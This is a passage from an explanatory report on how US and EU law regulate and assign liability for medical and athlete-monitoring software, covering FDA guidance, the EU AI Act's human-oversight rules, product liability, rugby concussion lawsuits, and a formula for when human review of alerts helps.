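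| Review | Let that professional independently review the basis of the advice, so as not to rely primarily on it |

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the tests. It is guidance, so it does not bind the agency or manufacturers.

Most health monitoring software fails the signal test. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum and gives examples instead of a cut-off. Software that checks a patient's pulse and blood oxygen every hour for signs of deterioration fails the test, but software that uses a lung patient's average daily step count to suggest follow-up options to a doctor can pass.

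Under the recommendation test, software may inform a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it, so it can list possible treatments but can't give a specific instruction. The agency relaxed this in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software passes the other tests. The National Law Review notes that the agency doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

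The new policy also covers some risk scores, which an FDA summary still listed as device functions in 2024. The FDA now does not enforce its device rules against software that gives doctors an estimate of a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or similar event, but estimates for the next 24 hours remain subject to those rules.

This exemption doesn't cover advice to patients or their carers, or to a coach, who is not a health care professional. An athletic trainer probably counts as a health care professional in states that license athletic trainers.

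### Why the clinician must be able to review the advice

Software that passes all four tests can reach hospitals without the FDA examining it. The clinician's review then replaces the FDA's, so the clinician needs enough information to carry it out.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers identify the data their software uses, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Manufacturers can keep the algorithm proprietary. One of the agency's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device even though it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, partly because the doctor can't see which details about the patient influenced the recommendation.

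This test covers what the software lets doctors do, not what they do with it, although the agency adds that some developers may need to test usability. The Pakistani trial suggests that making review possible doesn't ensure that it works.

Time-critical software fails the review test however well the manufacturer explains it. The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. The FDA uses that term for both following bad advice and failing to act because no prompt came.

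Until January 2026, urgency also counted against software under the recommendation test. The agency removed most of that language on 6 January and corrected two leftover references on 29 January. The change makes little difference to emergency alerts, because software that fails any one of the tests is a device. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device even if it uses only ordinary information from the patient's record.

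Urgent alerts leave the decision to the doctor, but the FDA still regulates them as devices, as it does machines that act alone. Device regulation therefore doesn't separate systems that alert from systems that act.

### The wellness policy and athlete wearables

Many athlete wearables never face these tests because their manufacturers don't sell them for a medical purpose. By law, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. Wellness hardware has no such exclusion. As Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026) explains, the FDA only chooses not to enforce the rules against it, so the agency could start enforcing them without a new law.

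The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, covers products that are low-risk and intended only for general wellness. Manufacturers may claim that a product tracks exercise, improves endurance or monitors the "frequency or impact of collisions" in recreational activities. One of the agency's examples is a wearable for elite athletes that measures electrolytes, lactate and haemoglobin without piercing the skin. It qualifies if the manufacturer has validated the readings, sells it only for exercise and fitness, and states that it is not for diagnosis.

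A product doesn't qualify if the manufacturer refers to a specific disease, uses a diagnostic threshold or claims "medical grade" accuracy, or if its alerts recommend or require specific clinical action. A qualifying product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, but it can't name a condition or call the reading abnormal. For example, a watch could tell a runner that her resting heart rate is outside its usual range and that a check-up may help, but not that she probably has an infection.

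The FDA notes that falling under the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective. Laws against misleading advertising still apply, but the agency doesn't check a "readiness" score before a club buys it.

### Closed-loop devices

Software that controls treatment has no comparable exemption. The FDA's September 2023 technical guidance on closed-loop devices recommends that manufacturers plan for faulty sensors and differences between patients, and provide a fallback mode for when automatic control fails. It also recommends that they consider whether users understand what the device is doing and can take over from it. The guidance doesn't call for a person to approve each adjustment. Instead, before the device goes on sale, the FDA examines how well it works without that approval.

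Insulin controllers also have binding requirements. In 2019, the FDA created a category for dosing algorithms that work with compatible pumps and glucose sensors. It put them in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, and requires clinical data and reliable communication between the algorithm, pump and sensor.

### How European device law classifies software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for advice that a doctor can check. It divides devices into four classes, from I (lowest risk) to III (highest risk), and its Rule 11 covers software.

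| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm | III |
| Informs decisions that could cause serious harm or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Monitors other bodily processes | IIa |
| Other medical software | I |

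Manufacturers of class I software generally declare for themselves that it meets the rules. Software in class IIa or higher needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check devices. Software for lifestyle or well-being isn't a medical device, so it has no class.

Rule 11 is open to interpretation, because almost any wrong diagnosis could contribute to a death in some circumstances. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of national authorities, makes the rule more specific by basing the class on how ill the patient is and how far the software's information determines the decision. For a patient in a critical condition, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, software that guides the next steps in IIb, and software that only informs the doctor in IIa. The doctor's freedom to decide matters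 in Europe too, but it lowers the software's class rather than exempting it from regulation.

Rule 22 covers devices that treat patients by themselves. It puts a treatment device in class III if the device's built-in diagnostic function largely determines how it manages the patient, whether or not it uses AI. The rule gives closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples.

The classes may change. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to put some software and some implantable devices in a lower class, and the proposal awaits a decision by the European Parliament and the Council.

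### Human oversight under Article 14

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment. In practice, that means most AI in devices of class IIa and above.

Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

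- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Oversight has to suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy, so a device may act without a person approving every action if somebody can supervise it. Designing a safe stop can take some thought. If an insulin pump stopped delivering insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes could become dangerously ill within hours, so the pump's safe state may have to be delivering a preset dose.

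Article 14 doesn't specify how to keep people aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual might satisfy a lenient regulator. Showing users how reliable each answer is, as in the follow-up to the Pakistani trial, would probably help more.

The Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an alert from such a system triggered a mandatory assessment in sport, a rule forbidding the doctor to overrule it would be hard to reconcile with the power to disregard the system's output. A governing body could reply that the doctor gets the decision back minutes later, during the assessment, and that this is enough oversight. No court has had to decide the point, because these requirements don't apply yet.

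### Which date applies to medical devices

The European Union AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set this date when it amended the Act in July. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and workforce management, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, gives the same dates and advises companies not to count on a further extension.

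The amendments moved industrial machinery from the Act's main requirements to sector-specific law. MedTech Europe, the medical technology trade association, had wanted similar treatment for its sector but didn't get it (MedTech Europe, *AI Act deal lands*, 2026).

It is still uncertain how much of Article 14 will apply to medical devices in 2028. The European Union amendments give the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit certain requirements because device law already protects people at least as well. It can limit the human oversight requirement.

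Many existing products will be exempt from the new requirements. If a manufacturer has put at least one unit of a model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that model unless it significantly changes the design. An insulin controller launched in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without satisfying Article 14, though device law would still apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

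### Three products under both systems

The table applies these rules to a training-load score sold to a club, a head-impact alert sent to a doctor, and an insulin controller.

| | Training-load score | Head-impact alert | Insulin controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. device law | Wellness product if sold for fitness; probably a device if sold to predict injuries | Possibly a wellness product if it only records impacts; probably a device if it prompts a concussion check | Device, class II |
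| EU device law | Not a device if sold for fitness; unclear if sold to predict injuries | Not a device if it only measures impacts; probably class IIa or higher if sold to help diagnose concussion | Device, class III |
| Article 14 | Possibly from December 2027, as workforce management | From August 2028, if it is a device of class IIa or higher and uses AI | From August 2028, if its algorithm counts as AI |
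| Who sets the response | The club | The sport's governing body | The manufacturer, within limits that regulators accept; the doctor and wearer adjust the settings |

The insulin controller is the clearest case. The FDA treats even an app that only calculates a dose as a device, because the app advises a patient and supports an urgent decision. A controller that also delivers the dose is even further from qualifying for the exemption.

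It is less clear whether the controller counts as AI in Europe. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude those that only follow rules written by people. Control-IQ combines a mathematical model with fixed thresholds, so the Act could cover or exclude it. A controller that learned from its wearer's data would almost certainly be covered. The wearer would oversee it at home, but she has no duties under the Act because she uses it privately. The manufacturer would still have to give her a way to override and stop it.

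The training-load score's regulatory status depends mostly on how the company advertises it. If the company promises better fitness, the score is a wellness product in the United States. If it promises to predict hamstring tears, that claim goes beyond fitness, and the decision-support exemption is unlikely to cover the score. A score based on continuous sensor data would fail the exemption's signal test, and one sold to coaches would fail its recommendation test. A score calculated from weekly training hours and shown to a team doctor along with the formula would be more likely to qualify.

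Europe's definition of a medical device covers the prediction and prevention of disease, but for injuries it mentions only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. Read literally, it leaves out software that forecasts a torn muscle in a healthy player. A company that also claimed to detect existing muscle damage would have a weaker case that its software falls outside the definition.

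The score may still come under the AI Act if the players are employees. Annex III includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks according to personal characteristics. A machine-learning score that a club used to choose its team might fit that description, and Article 14 would then apply from December 2027. It is less clear whether Annex III covers a score used only to protect players' health.

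The head-impact alert has the least certain regulatory status of the three. Recording collisions is an acceptable wellness claim in the United States, although the FDA refers to recreational activities, which may not include professional rugby. An alert that sends a player for a concussion check looks much more like a prompt for clinical action. The manufacturer could argue that its mouthguard only reports acceleration and that World Rugby chose what happens next, but that argument would be weaker if the manufacturer sold the alert to prompt concussion checks. If the alert is for medical use, it would fail both the signal test and the review test.

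In the EU, a mouthguard sold to help diagnose concussion would probably be a medical device, because the definition covers diagnosing an injury. Its class would depend on how much harm a missed concussion could cause. The AI Act could also apply, because the algorithm that grades noise uses machine learning. These EU rules don't apply to a Super League match in England, because Great Britain has its own device rules.

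The sport's governing body, rather than a device regulator, decides when a player must leave the field, whatever the mouthguard's legal status. If the mouthguard is only a wellness product, World Rugby's specification may be the only detailed standard for its accuracy. Governing bodies often have no equivalent rules for the training-load score, so the club's own policy may be the only rule on when a high score keeps a player out.

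## Who is liable when the decision was wrong?

A regulator's approval doesn't settle who pays when an athlete or patient gets hurt. If a doctor could accept or reject an alert, she is an obvious person to sue. If a device acted without her, its maker is an obvious target too. Many lawyers and the American Medical Association (AMA) would divide liability roughly along those lines. But courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, and cases about other automated systems show that a product's label is a poor predictor of who pays. In rugby, about 1,000 former players are suing governing bodies, partly for failing to take them off the field, and no court has yet ruled on whether anyone was at fault.

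### Four kinds of accountability

Suppose a race doctor lets a runner continue after an alert, and the runner suffers brain damage from heat stroke. The runner's family will probably want an explanation first. Whether or not the doctor made a mistake, she can describe what she saw and why she let the runner continue. The system's log can show what was on her screen, but not how she interpreted it.

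Professional discipline is about whether a doctor should keep her licence, and it doesn't require a serious injury. In 2009, a doctor cut the lip of a Harlequins rugby player, at his request, to hide his use of a fake blood capsule. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, gave her a formal warning, but it has no power to discipline a software company.

An employer or insurer often pays compensation for the harm on the doctor's behalf. Moral blame can fall on someone who owes no compensation, such as a coach who pressed the doctor to hurry. A company can also owe compensation for a defect that its engineers took reasonable care to avoid, and few people would blame those engineers.

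### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her harm. Medical malpractice is negligence by a professional. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual standard as the skill and care of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty. English courts generally accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors would support, if it is logically defensible.

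The claimant must also show that proper care would probably have prevented the injury. If prompt treatment would have given her only a 40 per cent chance of avoiding it, her claim in England will normally fail, however careless the doctor was. An employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence at work, so she can sue a hospital or club as well as its doctor.

Under strict product liability, the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the maker was careless. In Europe, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. American claimants typically allege a dangerous design or a failure to warn, and many states expect them to show that a safer design was feasible.

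A wrong result doesn't by itself prove a defect. If a maker discloses that its system misses one case of heat illness in ten, a runner whose case was missed needs evidence that the system should have performed better.

### One injury, four versions

Suppose the runner's athletics club organises the race and employs the doctor, and a national federation writes the rules. In each version below, the runner has heat stroke, isn't cooled in time and suffers permanent brain damage.

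| What happened | Possible defendants | What she must show |
|---|---|---|
| The system sends a correct alert, which the doctor ignores | The doctor; the club as her employer | A competent race doctor would have checked her, and prompt cooling would probably have prevented the damage |
| The system blames her confusion on low blood sodium, and the doctor treats her for that | The doctor and club; the maker | Against the doctor, that a competent one would have taken her temperature; against the maker, that the software was defective; against both, that the mistake caused the damage |
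| Staff stop her, but the rules oblige them to release her once her reading falls below 39.0 °C | The federation; perhaps the club and doctor | The federation owed her a duty of care, and a reasonable rule would have kept her out and probably prevented the damage |
| A cooling vest that should start by itself fails to start | The maker; the club if it chose, maintained or relied on the vest carelessly | The vest was defective, or the club was careless, and cooling would probably have prevented the damage |

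In the first version, the doctor might point out that only 27 per cent of the alerts were correct in the earlier example. American judges sometimes treat a failure to take a precaution as negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Here B is about a minute of the doctor's time, P is related to the 27 per cent chance that the runner is ill, and L is brain damage. The doctor would have to check about four runners to find one who was ill, which is hardly a burden. If forty alerts arrived at once, she would have a much better defence, and the club would have to explain why it had hired only one doctor.

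The runner would also have good evidence that cooling works. At the Falmouth Road Race in Massachusetts, medical staff used cold-water immersion to treat 274 cases of exertional heat stroke over 18 years, and every runner survived. Survival doesn't rule out lasting damage, but these results would help her show that prompt cooling would probably have made a difference.

In the second version, the capsule may have read low because the runner had just had a cold drink. The doctor can't defend herself merely by saying she relied on the reading, since a competent race doctor would measure a confused runner's temperature another way. The maker would make the same argument against her. A court can hold both the doctor and the maker liable and divide the compensation between them. If a false alert had instead stopped a healthy runner, the runner might have lost prize money, but courts rarely award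 compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases.

Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a surgeon could face a negligence claim for following a flawed recommendation or for ignoring a better one. A doctor therefore can't avoid this risk by always following the AI's recommendations or always ignoring them.

The third version has an English precedent. In 1991, the boxer Michael Watson suffered brain damage in a title fight. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2000 that the British Boxing Board of Control was liable because it controlled the medical arrangements and hadn't required adequate ringside resuscitation. The runner could argue that the federation had similar control over when she went back into the race. The federation could reply that its rule was reasonable for runners in general, even though it failed her. The doctor might still be at fault if she didn't warn the runner,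 who was free to stop.

A rule that forces removal is less likely to cause an injury. Gareth O'Brien lost playing time when his mouthguard triggered his removal for an assessment, but lost playing time would be a weak basis for a claim.

In the fourth version, nobody at the roadside decided against cooling the runner. She would probably sue the maker first, but the club could share liability if it had sent its medics home because it trusted the vest. Much of the evidence would be in logs that the maker controls.

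### Clinicians for assistive tools, makers for autonomous ones

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) says that most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. If an autonomous system causes harm, the natural defendants are its manufacturer or developer, the institution that uses it, and whoever maintains it. The reasoning is that whoever controls the decision can best prevent the harm.

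The AMA took a similar position in a 2019 policy, arguing that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and reduce them. Under the policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for system failures and wrong diagnoses, carry suitable insurance, and confirm this in their contracts with users. If someone mandates AI in a way that prevents others from reducing the risk, the AMA would hold whoever issued the mandate liable. In the third version of the runner's case, that would be the federation. The policy isn't law, and the AMA represents doctors.

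Digital Diagnostics, which makes the LumineticsCore eye-screening software, says it carries malpractice insurance and takes liability for the software's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription pilot, had obtained malpractice insurance covering its AI. Such insurance should cover a successful claim, but the patient still has to prove the claim.

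Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, would write the division into law by sorting medical AI into four levels, based largely on how far it decides by itself, and matching liability to the level. He opposes treating AI as a legal subject. Iong also rejects making the AI itself liable, because people would bear any penalty anyway and those who built or used the AI might escape responsibility.

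### Why courts may not follow the label

A judge has to apply negligence and product liability law to what happened, whatever the manufacturer calls its system. Courts have issued few rulings on medical AI. Basile, Bolcato and colleagues (2026), in *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm*, found none on AI-assisted decisions in orthopaedics. In a 2024 article on liability for health care AI, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha drew on 51 American cases about injuries involving software more generally.

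The maker of a system that only assists can still be liable, as a case involving Tesla's Autopilot shows. Autopilot requires the driver to supervise it and take over when necessary. In 2019, a driver using it in Florida reached for his phone and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing nearby. In August 2025, a jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. By analogy, a company that warns doctors to check every alert might still be liable if its design or advertising encourages them to trust the system.

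Makers of devices that act alone can also escape liability. In the United States, a 2008 Supreme Court ruling blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review, including implanted defibrillators. In 2007, Medtronic had withdrawn a type of defibrillator wire because it could break and cause unnecessary shocks or prevent necessary ones. In October 2010, Medtronic agreed to pay $268 million to settle lawsuits over the wire, without admitting liability. A day later, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of patients' claims under the 2008 ruling. The ruling probably wouldn't protect LumineticsCore to the same extent, because the device reached the market through a less demanding review.

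The word "autonomous" also has too many meanings to settle liability. In the AMA's billing codes, it includes software whose recommendation a clinician must accept before it takes effect. If that label determined liability, the software's maker would be liable for treatment that a doctor had approved.

The label also does not account for hospitals and clubs. Hashimoto and colleagues note that an institution can be liable for negligent implementation or oversight. For example, a hospital that had switched on Epic's first sepsis model without checking how the model performed on the hospital's own patients might have to explain why. Iong describes a stronger proposal, under which a hospital would keep its duty to provide safe care however autonomous its software was.

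Asking who controlled the decision is still a sensible way to start, but control is often shared. The person who set the threshold, the company that wrote the warning and the employer that decided how many staff would answer the alerts may each have had some control.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Basile and colleagues expect that doctors may have to justify departing from an AI recommendation, and that recommendations in a patient's record could be used against a doctor who didn't act on them. Experiments suggest that jurors would notice that the doctor had disagreed with the AI.

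In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer showed each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story about a cancer patient. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

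Participants judged doctors most favourably for accepting the AI's advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants judged doctors who gave the standard dose instead no more favourably than doctors who followed the advice. They seem to have given doctors credit both for standard care and for following the AI, so a doctor who had to choose between the two gained little from either choice.

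In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and judge whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50 per cent judged that the radiologist had not met this duty, compared with about 73 per cent when the AI had found it. For lung cancer, the shares were about 64 and 79 per cent.

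When the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed, telling participants how often it raised false alarms cut the share siding with the patient from 73 to 49 per cent. For lung cancer, the share fell only from 79 to 73 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. If seven in eight of a system's sepsis alerts were wrong, a doctor who ignored a correct one would therefore want the jury to know that.

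These participants read short descriptions alone, without opposing experts, a judge's instructions or a discussion with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also end before a verdict. But lawyers negotiate settlements partly by estimating what a jury would do, so even the fear of jurors' reactions could push doctors to follow the AI. That would add to automation bias and make doctors less useful as a check on the AI.

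### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Claims against software makers will become easier to bring in the European Union from December 2026. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI and software that runs online, as a product. The 1985 directive it replaces left this in doubt. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers and that liability remains strict.

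Makers of systems that keep learning can no longer escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from software or updates that remained within their control. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), courts will also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they assess whether it is defective. The same article says the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could help someone traumatised by a defibrillator's unnecessary shocks.

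Claimants also get better access to evidence. If the runner made a plausible claim that her vest was defective, a court could order the maker to hand over its logs. If the maker refused, the court would presume that the vest was defective unless the maker proved otherwise. Such an order could also help a rugby player find out how the mouthguard's proprietary software had graded a doubtful signal.

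A claimant has three years to sue from the time she knows about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. An overall limit of ten years also applies, extended to 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear. Even 25 years may be too short for a brain disease that develops in old age.

The directive covers products, not medical advice or sporting rules. If World Rugby sets the alert limit at 75 g and a concussed player's impact measures 60 g, a mouthguard that sends no alert has worked as specified. The player would have a stronger product claim if the mouthguard had recorded 60 g for an impact that was really 90 g. Only individuals can sue under the directive, so a club couldn't use it to recover the cost of losing a player to a false alert. National law still governs claims that a doctor, hospital or governing body was careless, since the European Commission has withdrawn a separate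 proposal on liability for AI.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, although Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) has "on or after" that date. The old law still covers earlier products, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will operate side by side for about ten years.

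Each member state has to turn the directive into national law, and not all were ready. In late October 2026, Germany had taken significant steps, while Spain was at an early stage. Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland hadn't published a draft, though the government said it would meet the 9 December deadline. A claimant normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a missed deadline could leave her relying on older national rules, which courts try to interpret in line with EU law.

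British law hasn't changed. In October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed bringing software and AI under the UK's strict liability rules. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to report late that year. The new directive may still affect British companies that sell to people in the EU.

### What the former rugby players allege

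The rugby litigation tests how far a governing body's duty extends. The defendants are World Rugby, the Rugby Football Union (RFU) and the Welsh Rugby Union in one group of cases, and the Rugby Football League and the British Amateur Rugby League Association in the other. The High Court summarised the claims in *Adam Hughes & Ors v World Rugby Limited & Ors* (2025). The players allege that repeated blows to the head caused brain damage and conditions such as early-onset dementia, Parkinson's disease and motor neurone disease. They say the governing bodies knew enough to foresee this but didn't do enough to reduce the risk or warn players about it. The alleged failures include not taking players off the field after collisions.

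The governing bodies deny wrongdoing. They dispute that they had a duty to protect players from long-term neurological disease, and World Rugby calls injuries an "inherent risk" of the sport, according to The Straits Times' *World Rugby, UK bodies lose bid to throw out concussion lawsuits*. They also dispute that rugby caused the conditions, and argue that the players sued too late and had accepted the risk (New Law Journal, *Law digests*, 2026). The players say they could not have accepted the risk because they were never told about it.

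Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. Mondaq's *The Future Of Contact Sport* distinguishes how a concussion is handled on the day from whether contact sport leads to brain disease years later, which is the central question in much of the current litigation. A player might prove that a doctor should have taken him off during a match, but not that the blows he took afterwards contributed to his dementia.

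So far the two sides have mostly argued over documents. The court plans to try a small number of representative cases, chosen from a pool of 56, to settle common issues and indicate how the others might turn out. The defendants say they can't choose fairly without the players' medical records. In July 2025, the court warned that it would strike out claims (end them without a trial) unless the players' lawyers produced the missing records. The players appealed and lost.

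In August 2026, Senior Master Cook, the judge managing the cases, allowed more than 500 claims to continue despite further failures. Parke's *Hundreds of rugby brain injury claims can proceed to trial, judge rules* reports that he made the decision "with some hesitation", and that he allowed the claims partly because the players had a new law firm and weren't themselves to blame. The players' side had to pay £2.8 million towards the defendants' legal costs, most of it by the end of October. Le Rugbynistère's *Qui paiera les 2,8 millions de livres du procès des commotions* reported early that month that it was unclear who would pay it.

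By mid-November, the claims were at risk again. UA.News' *Two lawsuits by rugby players with brain injuries could be struck out*, citing the Guardian, reports that the new lawyers had missed more deadlines and wanted an extension until January. The court heard that only 36 of the 385 players in the rugby union claim had letters confirming a diagnosis. The trial was due to start in October 2027.

### Stored alerts as evidence

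Many of the former players retired before live mouthguard alerts existed, so their cases will depend more on medical records, match footage and memory. Players who retire in the 2030s could have a record of thousands of impacts. Barclay writes in *We can protect rugby players’ brains without ruining the game* that the sport already collects huge amounts of data from elite players, including from mouthguards.

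The simplest case would be an alert that nobody acted on. If a player's mouthguard recorded an 80 g impact in the 20th minute and he stayed on until the 60th, the record would show a breach of the removal rule. In Super League, where the alert goes to the club's tablet, the club would have to explain what its medical staff did. The player would still have to show that staying on made his injury worse.

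A record of an alert followed by a proper assessment would help the defendants by showing that staff had followed the rule. A record could also count against a player who had refused to come off or hadn't worn his mouthguard.

Readings below the threshold may be more important. In the English club data, most impacts that led to men being removed from play were below the alert limit. A player concussed by a 60 g impact could argue that World Rugby had the technology to detect it but chose not to act. He could quote Allan and colleagues, who called the thresholds "sub-optimal". World Rugby could quote the same paper's estimate of how many alerts a much lower limit would produce. A court would then have to decide whether World Rugby's compromise was reasonable at the time.

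In a claim over long-term disease, years of readings could show how much force a player's head had absorbed. But researchers would first have to establish what level of exposure raises the risk of disease, and by how much. The defendants would also point out gaps and measurement errors in the readings.

A report launched in Parliament in November 2026 proposes combining anonymised mouthguard readings, scans and medical information in a central research database, according to LBC's *New report calls for regular brain scans and longer contact-training breaks*. The database could help establish whether repeated impacts generally cause disease, but a player trying to prove his own case would need records that identify him. British data-protection law generally lets him request a copy, but he can't get one if the club or company has already deleted the records.

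### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the human closest to an automated system for failures that person could barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

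One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light showed only that the system had signalled it to close, not whether it had. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and much of the blame fell on them. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at taking over.

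A nurse who has to answer dozens of sepsis alerts a shift is in a similar position. If she misses a correct one, the log will record the alert and her failure to respond. It may not record that she was with another patient, or that most of her previous alerts had been false. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a means of human oversight for high-risk systems, but a hospital could meet such a requirement on paper by appointing someone who has no time to do the job.

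Iong would respond that patients are worse off when nobody is clearly responsible. An injured patient might otherwise have to pursue a hospital, a software developer and a sensor manufacturer, each blaming the others. Iong therefore wants every medical use of AI to have one or more identifiable people or organisations responsible for it. Whoever is responsible would also have a reason to question the system before it goes live, and to switch it off if it starts making mistakes.

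These positions are easier to reconcile if the named party can be an organisation. The hospital can owe compensation while the nurse explains what she saw, and her professional regulator can judge her only on what she had the time and authority to do. Similarly, if Utah moves to checking a 10 per cent sample of prescription renewals, a doctor could reasonably answer for the renewals she reviewed, and Doctronic would have to answer for the rest.

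## How should the decision be assigned for a given intervention?

Choosing in advance who will make a decision makes it easier to say who should answer for it. A person who reviews a system's alerts prevents some needless interventions, but she also takes time and dismisses some correct alerts by mistake. She should make the decision if she prevents more harm than she causes. Otherwise, the system should act without her, or the rules should require her to follow the alert. A short formula can express this comparison, although people may disagree sharply about the numbers to put into it.

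### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they know for certain what is wrong. In the 1970s, the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how certain they need to be. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and F the harm of treating someone who doesn't. On average, treatment does more good than harm when

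p × B > (1 − p) × F,

which is the same as p > F ÷ (B + F). The right-hand side of the second version is the treatment threshold. If treating an ill person does 20 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or just under 5 per cent. If the benefit and harm are equal, it is 50 per cent.

The threshold is low for cooling a runner with suspected heat stroke because B is far larger than F. It is much higher for keeping a player out for a whole season based on a forecast.

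A doctor can often run a test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher "test-treatment" threshold. The test is worth doing only between the two, and a riskier or less reliable test narrows that range.

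Human review of an alert is similar to such a test. It takes time, it can approve an unnecessary intervention or reject a necessary one, and it is useful only if it could change what happens next.

### When review of an alert is worth having

A system's designers can either let it act on every alert it raises or have a person check each alert first. The choice depends on six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
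|---|---|
| p | Chance that the alert is right |
| F | Cost of a needless intervention |
| r | Share of false alerts that the reviewer lets through |
| d | Harm from the delay in each true case |
| m | Share of true cases that the reviewer wrongly dismisses |
| H | Harm of each wrong dismissal |

If the system acts on every alert, its false alerts cost (1 − p)F on average. A reviewer reduces this to (1 − p)rF. But every true case now has to wait, and she dismisses some of them, which adds p(d + mH). Review is therefore better when

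(1 − p)(1 − r)F > p(d + mH).

The left side is the harm she prevents by stopping false alerts, and the right side is the harm she causes by being slow or wrong.

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used similar reasoning to choose whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion combines each one's rates of misses and false alarms with how serious those errors are and how probable a failure is. The formula above covers a narrower situation, in which the machine has already raised the alert and the person only decides whether to follow it.

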